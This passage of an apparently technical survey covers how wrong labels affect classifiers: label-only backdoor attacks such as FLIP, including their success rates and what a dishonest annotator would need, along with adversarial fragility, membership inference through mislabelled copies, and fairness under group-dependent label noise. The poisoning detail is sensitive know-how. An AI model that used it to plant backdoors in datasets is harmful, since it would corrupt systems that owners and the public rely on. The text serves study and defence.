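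Even labeling randomly chosen trucks as "deer" is far more targeted than random error. If 1,000 errors fell at random across the whole dataset, only about 11 trucks would be labeled "deer". Mislabeling 500 randomly chosen trucks gave a success rate of just 7.7%, so mislabeling 11 would have almost no effect.

Relabelling trucks at random reaches an attack success rate of 94.9% only when the attacker changes 5,000 labels, which is every truck in the training set. The network then has no correctly labelled trucks to learn from, so it classifies trucks as deer with or without the trigger. Clean accuracy falls by nearly ten points to 83%, consistent with losing one class in ten. A high attack success rate is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the network still classifies ordinary images correctly.

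FLIP has a milder version of this problem. With 1,000 changes it lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with the earlier estimate of about 0.3 points for 1,000 random errors. One likely reason is that FLIP concentrates its errors. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) found that 1,297 of 1,500 changes were to images of trucks, or about a quarter of all the trucks in the dataset. The new label was "deer" in 1,209 cases, so roughly a fifth of the images labelled "deer" would show something else, and an owner who looked through a few dozen of them would notice the errors.

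### Where FLIP is weak

FLIP does much less well in several other settings. All the figures below are success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | 500 changes | 1,000 changes | 1,500 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, sinusoidal trigger | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-32, trigger of three pixels | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| VGG-19, sinusoidal trigger | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, sinusoidal trigger | 14.5% | 31.1% | 40.2% |
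| ResNet-32, random trucks relabelled instead of FLIP | 7.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% |

The label-only attack fails most clearly with the three-pixel trigger, which changes so little of the image that clean images probably offer few ways to imitate its effect. An attacker who can alter the training images doesn't have this problem, since the original backdoor triggers were small patches of pixels.

The attack needed more label changes on VGG-19, an older and much larger type of network, than on a ResNet, even when Jha and colleagues designed the labels specifically for VGG-19. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 57%.

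The vision transformer is closest to current practice, because the owner starts from a model that someone else trained on ImageNet and adjusts only the final layer. Wrong labels can't affect the rest of the network, which probably explains much of the transformer's resistance. But Jha and colleagues designed these labels for a ResNet-32, which has about half a million weights compared with the transformer's 86 million. An attacker who prepared labels for the transformer might do better. A 40% success rate would also be serious for many owners, especially since clean accuracy was still 94.3%.

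FLIP works against more than one class of image. When the attacker wanted the trigger to make the classifier label images of any other class as deer, changing 1,000 labels gave a success rate of 88.9% and changing 1,500 gave 95.6%.

### Other researchers' results

Dey and Islam repeated the experiment with the labels Jha and colleagues released. With 3% of the labels changed, the sinusoidal trigger succeeded on 99.7% of triggered trucks, averaged over three training runs, and clean accuracy was 89.5%. The original figures were 99.8% and 89.9%.

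Using the released labels shows that they plant a backdoor in a network somebody else trains, but not that somebody else could produce such labels. Dey and Islam also produced their own with the same software, for three other pairs of classes and again with 1,500 changed labels. With the trigger present, 99.4% of cars were classified as trucks, 94.7% of dogs as cats and 94.4% of cats as dogs. Some of the dogs would have been mistaken for cats anyway, since a network trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

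The mislabelled dogs are more worrying than the mislabelled trucks. No honest annotator would label hundreds of trucks "deer", but people confuse small, blurred pictures of dogs and cats. A dataset owner who found several hundred dogs labelled "cat" could easily take them for honest mistakes.

When Dey and Islam tested the patch trigger, it worked on only 32.4% of the images, compared with 99.9% for Jha and colleagues. They ran this test once, and they put the patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues had put it in all four. The two results therefore aren't comparable, and the lower one doesn't show that the original was wrong.

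Xu and colleagues are more critical of FLIP. They tested it and the two other attacks described above on six datasets, and report that these methods had to change about 10% of the labels to reach an average success rate of 50.9%, and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. They also say that FLIP depends heavily on the attacker knowing which type of network the owner will use. Jha and colleagues found that it depends less on this. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 worked on 98.0% of triggered images when the owner trained a ResNet-18 instead, but on only 63.0% when the owner trained a VGG-19.

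Part of the disagreement comes from Xu and colleagues' choice of datasets and networks, and from their requirement that the trigger work on images of every class. Like Jha and colleagues, they also had their own attack to promote. The evidence that FLIP works is strong for CIFAR-10 with small ResNets, but weak for larger images and other networks.

The newer attack by Xu and colleagues is the more serious threat if its results hold up. It again uses a feature that some images already have, but relies on an image-generating model to find one that is easy to recognise and unrelated to the class, such as a particular background colour. A network can learn such a feature from very few examples. Across the six datasets, changing 0.5% of the labels gave an average success rate of 92.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

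On CIFAR-10, a noise rate of 0.1% was enough for a 98.5% success rate. That is 50 wrong labels in 50,000, fewer than in the published test labels of most well-known datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the success rate fell from 96.7% at a noise rate of 1% to 45.9% at 0.1%. This drop is evidence that the wrong labels cause the effect. The attacker also runs each image through the generating model before showing it to the classifier, and if that alteration alone were enough to fool any classifier, the success rate wouldn't depend on the number of wrong labels.

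The attack is also harder to notice when it needs fewer labels. The feature is about as common in ordinary test images as in the training images, so the loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to the share of labels changed. Changing 0.1% of the labels should lower accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the difference between two training runs on the same data. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded every time against five training methods built to cope with random label errors.

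### How realistic the attacker is

None of these attacks requires much knowledge of the owner's system. In the multi-label attack and in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker doesn't know what kind of network the owner will train. FLIP also takes little computing time. Jha and colleagues estimate that preparing the labels takes less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

The harder requirement is access to the data. In its main experiments, FLIP chooses the best images to relabel from the whole training set. A labelling company with the entire contract can do that, but an individual worker sees only part of the set. Jha and colleagues also tested an attacker who can see and relabel only some of the images.

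| Share of the dataset the attacker sees | Success with 500 changes | With 1,000 | With 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 68.4% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With 20% of the data, FLIP does no better than relabelling random trucks. A fifth of the dataset contains only about 1,000 trucks, so an attacker who makes 1,000 changes has hardly any choice about which ones to relabel. Test questions would also be much more likely to reveal the attack, because 1,000 wrong labels are 10% of a fifth of the contract, compared with 2% of the whole.

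The newer attack needs access to fewer images. With access to 10% of them, it succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.4% and 1.3% for FLIP in the same test. A single busy worker could plausibly label 10% of a small dataset, but not of one with millions of images.

None of these success rates accounts for repeated labelling. Suppose the owner randomly assigns three workers to each image and takes the majority label, and honest workers are always right. An attacker who controls some of the workers can then decide an image's label only if they control at least two of the three workers assigned to it.

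An attacker who controls 10% of the workers decides 2.8% of the labels, by the same calculation used earlier for independent mistakes. In CIFAR-10 that is 1,400 images, of which about 140 are trucks, too few for FLIP. The newer attack worked with 10% of the labels, and deciding that many takes about 20% of the workers. This is possible because one person can register many accounts on an anonymous marketplace, but it is much harder than registering one.

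Honest workers' mistakes help the attacker. When two honest workers disagree about a blurred image, a dishonest third can decide the result by siding with the one who is wrong. This limits which images the attacker can target, but in the relabelled CIFAR-10 described earlier, the three workers disagreed on about 40% of the images.

Having several workers label each image doesn't protect against a dishonest company that employs all of them or edits the results before delivering them. An owner is therefore most exposed to a backdoor planted through labels alone when one supplier labels the whole dataset and the owner checks only the overall error rate. Dividing the work among many unconnected people, and having several of them label each image, reduces the risk.

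The attacker also needs a way to trigger the backdoor. With FLIP and the newer attack, someone has to alter the image before it reaches the classifier. This is easy if the classifier screens pictures that the public uploads, but much harder if the images come straight from a camera inside the owner's factory. A backdoor that responds to a combination of objects doesn't require altering the image, because the attacker can arrange the objects in front of the camera or wait for them to appear together.

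## Fragile predictions and leaked training data

Accidental labelling errors can weaken a classifier's security, as can the deliberate ones needed to plant a backdoor through labels. A network that fits a wrong label gives a wrong answer at that point, and an outsider who had no part in the labelling can later alter other inputs to move them towards that point. Wrong labels can also help outsiders work out which records the owner used for training.

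### Small changes to an input

Image classifiers often fail on pictures that have been altered too slightly for people to notice. Researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change and call this limit the perturbation budget, ρ. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 0.004 is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Adversarial risk is the probability that some change within the budget makes the model answer wrongly:

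R(f, ρ) = P(some z within distance ρ of x has f(z) ≠ f*(x))

Here x is a random input, f is the trained classifier and f* is the correct rule. When ρ = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. This attacker works out a separate change for each input, usually by following the network's gradients, unlike a backdoor attacker, who fixes the trigger in advance.

A few wrong labels can raise the adversarial risk a lot while hardly affecting accuracy. In an earlier example of benign overfitting, each of 1,000 wrong labels spoiled the answer for one input in ten million, which added errors on at most 0.01% of inputs. Suppose now that the inputs are points spread evenly over a map, that neighbouring points belong to the same class, and that each spoiled region is a tiny circle. If an attacker can move an input by 99 times the radius of such a circle, every input within 100 radii of a wrong label is vulnerable.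 That larger circle has 10,000 times the area, so each wrong label endangers one input in 1,000. With 1,000 wrong labels in random places, the share of inputs near at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A test set would show a loss of 0.01 percentage points, and an attacker could still change the answer for most inputs.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on a simple problem. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a small network and attacked it by changing each input pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

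The outcome depended on whether the network could memorise the wrong labels. With very little speckle, the images of each digit were nearly identical, so the network couldn't fit contradictory labels, and its ordinary and adversarial errors both stayed low. With somewhat more speckle, it began to memorise the wrong labels, and its adversarial error rose rapidly while its ordinary error remained very low. With the most speckle, it fitted every label and both errors rose, the adversarial one faster. In a plot of the network's internal representation of the images, most of the successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training images, as expected from the map example.

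They found the same gap between the two errors on the full MNIST collection and with three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, read some values off the CIFAR-10 curves. At a noise rate of 10%, a budget of 0.004 was enough for an adversarial error of 80%, and at 70% noise, 0.001 was enough. If these budgets use the usual scale, the second is smaller than one brightness step, so an attacker couldn't save the altered picture in an ordinary image file and would have to feed the pixel values to the network directly.

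Wrong labels don't account for all of the 80%. Networks trained on correct labels are vulnerable to small changes too, and Sanyal and colleagues stress that removing the wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust. They attribute part of the problem to the features that networks learn.

### A guarantee for any model that fits its labels

Paleka and Sanyal proved that, with enough training data, random label errors guarantee a high adversarial risk for any classifier that interpolates its training set. For two classes and a bounded region C of possible inputs, let

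- μ(C) be the probability that a random input falls in C,
- N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover C,
- m be the number of training examples and η the noise rate,
- δ be the chance that the guarantee fails.

If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) · η)) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

The proof relies on the fact that two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are never more than ρ apart. If the ball contains a mislabelled training example that the classifier has fitted, an attacker can move any other input in the ball onto that example. For inputs of the same true class, the answer there is wrong. The rest of the proof counts how many inputs share a ball with such an example:

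1. Take the more common class in C. It has at least half of the region's probability.
2. Ignore every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of this class. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold at most half of it, and the remaining balls hold at least the other half.
3. A training example of this class falls in a given remaining ball and has a wrong label with probability at least η/(2N). With m as large as the theorem requires, every remaining ball very probably receives at least one.

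All inputs of that class in the remaining balls are then vulnerable, and they account for at least a quarter (half of a half) of the region's probability.

An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues assumed that the data form dense clusters and that each cluster contains only one class. The newer theorem needs neither assumption, but it requires an enormous amount of data unless the inputs are very similar to each other. With 50,000 examples, 2% wrong labels and δ = 5%, it covers the whole range of inputs only if 18 balls can contain them.

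The theorem needs far more training data for photographs, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and an MNIST image has 784. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that a budget of 0.2 would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, although the effect already appears in experiments with 50,000. Their estimate is rough. If each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, exactly 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, cover all possible images, which would still require an impossible number of training images.

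The theorem is more useful for a small, dense part of the data. Suppose 10% of a camera's pictures show the same empty road and are similar enough to fit in one ball. At 2% noise, about 15,000 training examples are enough for the theorem to apply, but it guarantees an adversarial risk of only 2.5%.

Real images might also vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. If they varied in k independent ways, the number of balls would grow like (1/ρ)ᵏ. With a quarter of the budget, the same risk would then require about 4ᵏ times as many wrong labels. On the CIFAR-10 curves, seven times as many were enough, so k would have to be about 1.4. Photographs of animals and vehicles surely vary in more ways than that, so the theorem can't explain the experiments.

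### Wrong regions that spread where there are no data

A proof could close this gap only by assuming more about the data or the model. Paleka and Sanyal describe a classifier that follows the correct rule everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points. This classifier fits every wrong label, but if the inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, hardly any of them lie near a mislabelled point, so it has almost no adversarial risk.

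Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce classifiers like that. To show what might happen instead, the researchers imagine data that lie along a line on a sheet of paper. The classifier has to give the wrong answer at each mislabelled point on the line, but no training example determines its answers above or below the line. Each wrong region could be shaped like a T, narrow where it touches the line and wide above it. Inputs on the line under the crossbar would still get the right answer, so accuracy would barely change, but an attacker could push any of them up into the crossbar. If the crossbars were wide enough, a handful of wrong labels would make a large share of the inputs vulnerable. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not an exact account of neural networks.

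Benign overfitting provably makes linear regression vulnerable to attack. The model fits the label errors along directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary, but an attacker can move an input in those directions. Suppose fitting the errors adds a weight of 10 along a direction in which ordinary inputs vary by about 0.001. Ordinary predictions then shift by about 0.01, but an attacker who moves an input by 0.1 in that direction shifts its prediction by 1.

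Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the standard solution, which fits the data with the smallest weights, is always vulnerable when its overfitting is benign, even if the correct rule is robust. They also showed that under suitable conditions, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, has no penalty strength that keeps both the ordinary risk and the adversarial risk low.

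### Random errors do more harm than human ones

For accuracy, errors without a pattern are the mildest kind. For adversarial risk they appear to be worse than the errors people make.

Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10 (about 9% wrong) and CIFAR-100 (about 40% wrong) until the networks fitted every label. They compared these networks with some trained on the original labels and others trained on labels with random errors at the same rates. On both datasets, random errors made the network easier to attack than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. They published these results as curves without exact values.

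They think this is because people mostly mislabel unusual pictures. They measured how unusual each CIFAR-10 image was by how much worse a network classified it after training without it, and the images that workers had mislabelled scored above average. An unusual picture has few others near it, so a region of wrong answers around it puts few inputs at risk. A random error is more likely to affect a typical picture, which has many close neighbours.

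They also proved that this can happen in a simple model. Half the data belong to A common groups and the other half to B rare groups, where B is much larger than A. If label errors fall on all the data at rate η, any interpolating classifier has a large adversarial risk. If they fall only on the rare groups at rate 2η, the overall error rate is the same, but some interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of only about A/B.

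This is reassuring only for mistakes on unusual inputs. The CIFAR workers confused blurred animals and vehicles, but raters who misread a common slang expression would mislabel many typical comments. The experiment did not test that kind of mistake.

Paleka and Sanyal also conclude that random label errors are almost as harmful as the worst poisoning. In their theorem, the attacker can insert any inputs with wrong labels. Random errors guarantee at least half of that attacker's adversarial risk if the budget ρ is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. This factor isn't small in practice. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 wrong labels in 50,000 makes half of all inputs vulnerable. For random errors at the same noise rate to make at least a quarter vulnerable with 95% confidence, their formula requires about two million training examples, 40,000 of them with wrong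 labels.

The comparison also covers only the harm that is unavoidable for every interpolating model. An attacker who exploits how a particular kind of network learns can do much more harm with the same number of wrong labels, as FLIP does when it plants a backdoor.

### Models trained to resist small changes

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the owner attacks the network throughout training and trains it on the altered inputs with their original labels. This makes wrong labels harder to memorise. To fit a deer labelled "truck", the network must also classify every slightly altered version of the picture as a truck, and some of those versions may resemble correctly labelled deer.

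Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, and 994 of those labels were wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that robust training ignores label errors, but the network still fitted roughly seven out of eight wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and one random label in ten is right by chance, so about 8,100 of the labels must have been wrong.

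Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.8% with a small training budget and to 81.6% with a budget four times as large. This is partly because the network can't distinguish a rare but correctly labelled dog from a cat labelled "dog", and it learns neither. The owner loses accuracy on the unusual inputs for which correct labels are hardest to get.

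The defence has some theoretical support. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit wrong labels and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial risk, if the adversarial changes to the inputs are moderate and the data follow a particular statistical model. Fitting wrong labels therefore doesn't always make a classifier fragile.

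However, adversarial training can introduce its own label errors. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that each altered input keeps the original's label, even though the alteration may have changed how likely each class is. An owner who uses this defence may therefore have to deal with some wrong labels even after buying perfect ones.

Stopping training early takes less computation and also protects accuracy. In the two-digit experiment, far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 training steps, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, than after 160.

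### Finding out who is in the training set

Fitting individual labels also creates a privacy problem. In membership inference, someone who has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If the training set consists of records from patients in a medical trial, the answer may reveal a diagnosis.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, showed that adding mislabelled copies of a record to the training set makes it much easier to infer whether the correctly labelled record was also there. The attacker adds a few copies, all with the same wrong label, and after training checks how much confidence the model gives to the record's correct label.

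One example was a picture of a ship. Without mislabeled copies of it in the training set, the model's confidence in "ship" was between 99.99% and 100% if the original was in the set and between 99.98% and 100% if it wasn't, so the two cases were nearly impossible to tell apart. With 16 mislabeled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was present and at most 2.4% if it was absent, so any value above 2.4% revealed that the original was in the training set.

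Correctly labelled copies wouldn't help the attacker, because the model would then be confident whether or not the original was in the training set. Wrong labels work because they leave the original as the only evidence for the right answer. The effect is clearest in a classifier that takes a vote among the five nearest training examples. The attacker adds four exact copies of the record, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, and a slightly altered fifth copy with the same wrong label. If the original is in the training set, the five nearest examples are the original and the four exact copies, and the right label wins by three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes its place and the wrong label wins by three to two.

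For the main experiment, the researchers picked 250 images from CIFAR-10 and 250 from CIFAR-100 and added between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of each. They trained 128 networks per dataset on random halves of the data, so about half of the networks saw each image.

| Measure | Dataset | No copies | Mislabelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members identified, with 0.1% false alarms | CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% |
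| Members identified, with 0.1% false alarms | CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% |
| False alarms, with half of members identified | CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0.05% |
| False alarms, with half of members identified | CIFAR-100 | 2.5% | 0.025% |

A false alarm is an image that the attacker wrongly believes was in the training set. Reaching 59% took eight copies per image, or about 0.03% of the training set. Typical images, which are normally the safest, lost the most protection. Among the 5% of CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to identify, four copies raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%.

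Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88% when the researchers attacked all 250 images at once with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies. An attacker targeting one person would need only a few copies, which would hardly affect the test score.

### What an annotator could do

This attacker adds examples to the training set, which an ordinary annotator can't do. The attack applies to companies that collect data from the public or train on data pooled with a partner. An annotator has already seen the records the owner sent, so the privacy risk comes mainly from outsiders who query the finished model.

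Ordinary labelling mistakes can expose a record to those outsiders without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the images they could identify without adding copies tended to be outliers, such as a bird that CIFAR-10 labels "cat" and a horse labelled "deer". A network that wasn't trained on the horse image would probably classify it as a horse, so a confident "deer" suggests that the network memorised the image and its wrong label.

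A dishonest annotator might be able to imitate the full attack if the dataset already contains near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same person taken seconds apart. The annotator would mislabel some of them consistently, and a different annotator would label the target correctly. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test this, but they tested an attacker who had a similar-looking image instead of the exact target. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of members identified fell by a factor of less than 1.6, so near-duplicates may well be good enough.

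Another experiment came closer to an attack through labels alone. Two parties pooled 12,500 CIFAR-10 images each, and the malicious party gave the same label to all of its images, which were otherwise ordinary. This raised the share of the other party's images that it could identify from 9% to 16%, again with 0.1% false alarms. A supplier who labelled half of an owner's dataset could do the same, but about 45% of all the labels would be wrong, which even a careless owner would notice.

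Owners can protect against the targeted attack by limiting each example's influence on training. When each example's loss was capped, adding more mislabelled copies weakened the attack, because the original could no longer strongly counteract them. But a moderate cap didn't stop the malicious partner's attack, and a very strict one lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 87%. Differential privacy, a family of training methods that provably limits each example's influence, gives a guarantee that holds even if some of the training data are malicious.

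## Wrong labels and unequal error rates between groups

Wrong labels can also make a classifier treat groups of people unequally. A classifier that screens job applications may be right 90% of the time overall and still reject qualified applicants from one group far more often than those from another. This difference is called a disparity.

### Ways to compare groups

Suppose annotators label past applications "qualified" or "unqualified", and an owner uses the labels to train a classifier that accepts or rejects new applicants. Write Y = 1 if an applicant really is qualified, Ŷ = 1 if the classifier accepts them, and A for their group. Each of the common fairness measures requires some quantity to be the same in every group a:

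- Demographic parity compares the share of applicants accepted, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).
- Equal opportunity compares the share of qualified applicants accepted, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), also known as the true positive rate.
- Equalised odds compares the true positive rate and also the false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), which is the share of unqualified applicants accepted.
- Predictive parity compares the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a).

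Calibration within groups applies to classifiers that give a probability instead of a yes or no. It requires P(Y = 1 | score = r, A = a) = r, so in each group, 80% of the applicants with a score of 80% are qualified.

A classifier can satisfy one fairness measure and fail another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified in the first group and 200 in the second. If the classifier accepts 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups, it satisfies equalised odds. But it accepts 50% of the first group and 26% of the second, which violates demographic parity. In the first group, 90% of those it accepts are qualified, compared with 69% in the second, which violates predictive parity.

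The owner uses the labels both to train the classifier and to check how fairly it treats each group. Demographic parity is the only fairness measure the owner can check without them.

### The same noise rate in every group

Even if annotators make mistakes equally often in every group, wrong labels can raise the error rate more for a small group. Suppose that a shortage of data adds about 1/√n to a group's error rate, where n is the number of training examples from that group. With correct labels, this adds 1 percentage point for a group of 10,000 and 10 points for a group of 100. At 20% noise, the inverse-square rule for random errors implies that each example is worth 36% as much as a correctly labeled one. The shortage then adds 1.7 and 16.7 points, and the gap between the groups widens from 9 points to 15.

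Adebayo and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect the largest and smallest demographic groups in six prediction tasks, including income, employment, loan default and whether an online comment is toxic. They flipped randomly chosen training labels, retrained the classifier and measured its calibration error for each group on an unaltered test set. Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a classifier gives and how often it is right. In every task, it changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group, where flipping 5% of the training labels was enough to change it significantly.

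They suggest that the larger group still has enough correct labels for the classifier to learn from. Flipping labels at random affects about the same proportion of every group, so the difference must come from the number of correct labels left, rather than from a smaller proportion of wrong labels in the larger group, which they also suggest as a possible explanation. Their neural network was less sensitive to the errors than their simpler models.

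Three training methods designed for noisy labels didn't remove the difference between groups in a test on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where inverted images served as the minority group and made up 30% of the data. Calibration held up in the majority group until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but in the minority group it was sensitive to errors even at low noise rates.

### Errors in the labels used for a fairness check

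Adebayo and colleagues also flipped test labels while keeping the classifier fixed. In one income task, flipping 10% of them changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%. The changes were again larger for the smallest group than for the largest.

Some of this change is predictable and doesn't depend on group size. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a set of applicants a score of 90%, 90% of them are qualified. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 82% of them are labeled "qualified", so the classifier seems to be off by 8 points. Small groups also have more random variation. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the share of wrong labels typically varies by about 3 points in a group of 100 and by 0.3 points in a group of 10,000.

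The researchers reported percentage changes, which also depend on each group's starting value. Adding 2 points doubles a 2-point calibration error but raises a 10-point error by only a fifth. They also reported each group's figures separately, so the results don't directly show how much the gap between groups grew.

How common the positive class is in each group can matter more for true positive rates than how large each group is. Suppose two groups have 10,000 people each, and 5% of the test labels in each are wrong. Half of the first group has a disease, but only 5% of the second does. A perfect classifier identifies every case.

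| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 500 |
| Of these, labelled "ill" | 4,750 | 475 |
| Healthy people labelled "ill" | 250 | 475 |
| Measured true positive rate | 95% | 50% |

The classifier never makes a mistake, but it seems to miss half of the cases in the second group, because half of the people labelled "ill" there are healthy. If its owner tried to correct this apparent disparity, the classifier would start making mistakes.

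### Finding the labels that matter most

Adebayo and colleagues propose that owners look for the training labels with the most influence on a fairness measure. Retraining the classifier once for every label would take too long, so they estimate the effect of a small change to the label of training example zⱼ as

−∇M(S)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇y∇ℓ(zⱼ)

The last factor measures how much changing the label would change that example's push on the classifier's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts the change in push into an estimated change in the weights. The first factor gives the effect of that weight change on M(S), the fairness measure computed on a set S of test examples from one group.

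To test the method, they flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels, ranked the training examples by influence on calibration, and counted how many of the top 50 had flipped labels. Their method did 10% to 40% better than the alternatives. One alternative, ranking examples by how badly the classifier fitted them, fails when a network has memorised its wrong labels and fits them as well as the correct ones.

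Another test started with 20% of the training labels wrong. Automatically reversing the labels of the 20% of examples with the most influence, then training the classifier a little further, improved calibration in every group, and most in the smallest. Such relabelling provably can't make calibration worse if the loss is convex, but deep networks don't have a convex loss.

The method also has a practical weakness because it measures influence on a test set. If the test labels share the errors of the training labels, an owner trying to correct the classifier could push it towards the wrong answers.

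### When annotators err more often in one group

In real data, noise rates often differ between groups. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, cite medical research which found that women and people on low incomes often receive less accurate diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses. Labels taken from these diagnoses are therefore wrong more often for those groups. Suppose 10% of women have an illness and doctors miss 30% of cases, so 7% are diagnosed. A classifier whose scores for women average 7% will pass a calibration check against the diagnoses, although 10% of women have the illness.

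Criminal records can be much less accurate. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that people of all races in the United States use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, while some states have sent black men to prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men. A classifier trained to predict drug offences from prison records would mostly learn whom the police and courts pursue.

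Many developers try to remove disparities by adding a fairness constraint to training. The procedure then looks for the most accurate classifier whose true positive rates, for instance, are about equal across groups. But it can only measure those rates against the labels it has. If errors within a group depend only on the true class, the measured rate is

measured TPR = w · TPR + (1 − w) · FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates on correct labels, and w is the share of people with positive labels who really are positive. In the disease example, the classifier had a TPR of 1, an FPR of 0 and a w of 0.5 in the second group, which gives 50%.

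To see how a constraint can go wrong, suppose two groups of applicants each contain 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people. Group A's labels are all correct. In group B, the annotators don't recognise some foreign certificates and label 30 of the unqualified applicants "qualified". A perfect classifier accepts the 100 qualified applicants in each group. Its measured true positive rate is 100% in group A but 100/130, or 77%, in group B, so the classifier appears to discriminate against group B.

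If the classifier has no information about an applicant's group, its TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. The measured rates are then equal only if TPR = 0.77 · TPR + 0.23 · FPR, which requires TPR = FPR. The constraint therefore forces the classifier to accept qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has symmetric noise.

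A classifier that has group membership as an input does less harm, because it can get the same result by rejecting 23 of group A's 100 qualified applicants. Those 23 are still harmed by the annotators' mistakes in labeling the other group.

One experiment used Adult, a collection of US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the training data, 30% of the women's labels were flipped at random and the men's were left unchanged.

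| | No constraint | Equal true positive rates required |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8, as the developers intended, but it did so by making the classifier label nearly everyone positive. Accuracy fell more for the men, whose labels were all correct, than for the women.

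### False fairness

A fairness constraint can also equalize two groups' true positive rates on the noisy labels while leaving them unequal on the correct labels. In a small example by Wang and colleagues, a quarter of group B's labels are wrong and group A's are correct. The constrained classifier's true positive rate is 50% in both groups when measured on the noisy labels, but on the correct labels it is 50% for A and 67% for B. Without the constraint, the rates on the correct labels would have been 100% for A and 67% for B, so the constraint halved A's rate without improving B's.

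One experiment on the Adult dataset measured how much disparity remains after training with equalised odds as the constraint when a share of the women's training labels has been flipped. The trained classifier was tested against the original labels.

| Women's labels flipped | Largest gap between men and women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 points | 83.8% |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 83.2% |
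| 20% | 3.8 points | 82.1% |
| 30% | 7.2 points | 81.4% |
| 40% | 5.1 points | 79.6% |

The gap is the difference between the groups in true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger. It doesn't grow steadily as the share of wrong labels rises, so chance probably accounts for part of it. But with 10% of the women's labels wrong, the gap was about eight times as large as with none wrong, while overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

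Enforcing equal opportunity doesn't backfire under one common kind of bias, where annotators wrongly reject some qualified people but never approve an unqualified one. Everyone with a positive label is then truly positive, so w = 1 in the formula for the measured rate, and the measured true positive rate is correct. This holds only if the qualified people they reject resemble those they approve. If the annotators reject every qualified applicant with a foreign certificate, the remaining positive labels include no such applicants, and the measured rate doesn't reflect how the classifier treats them.

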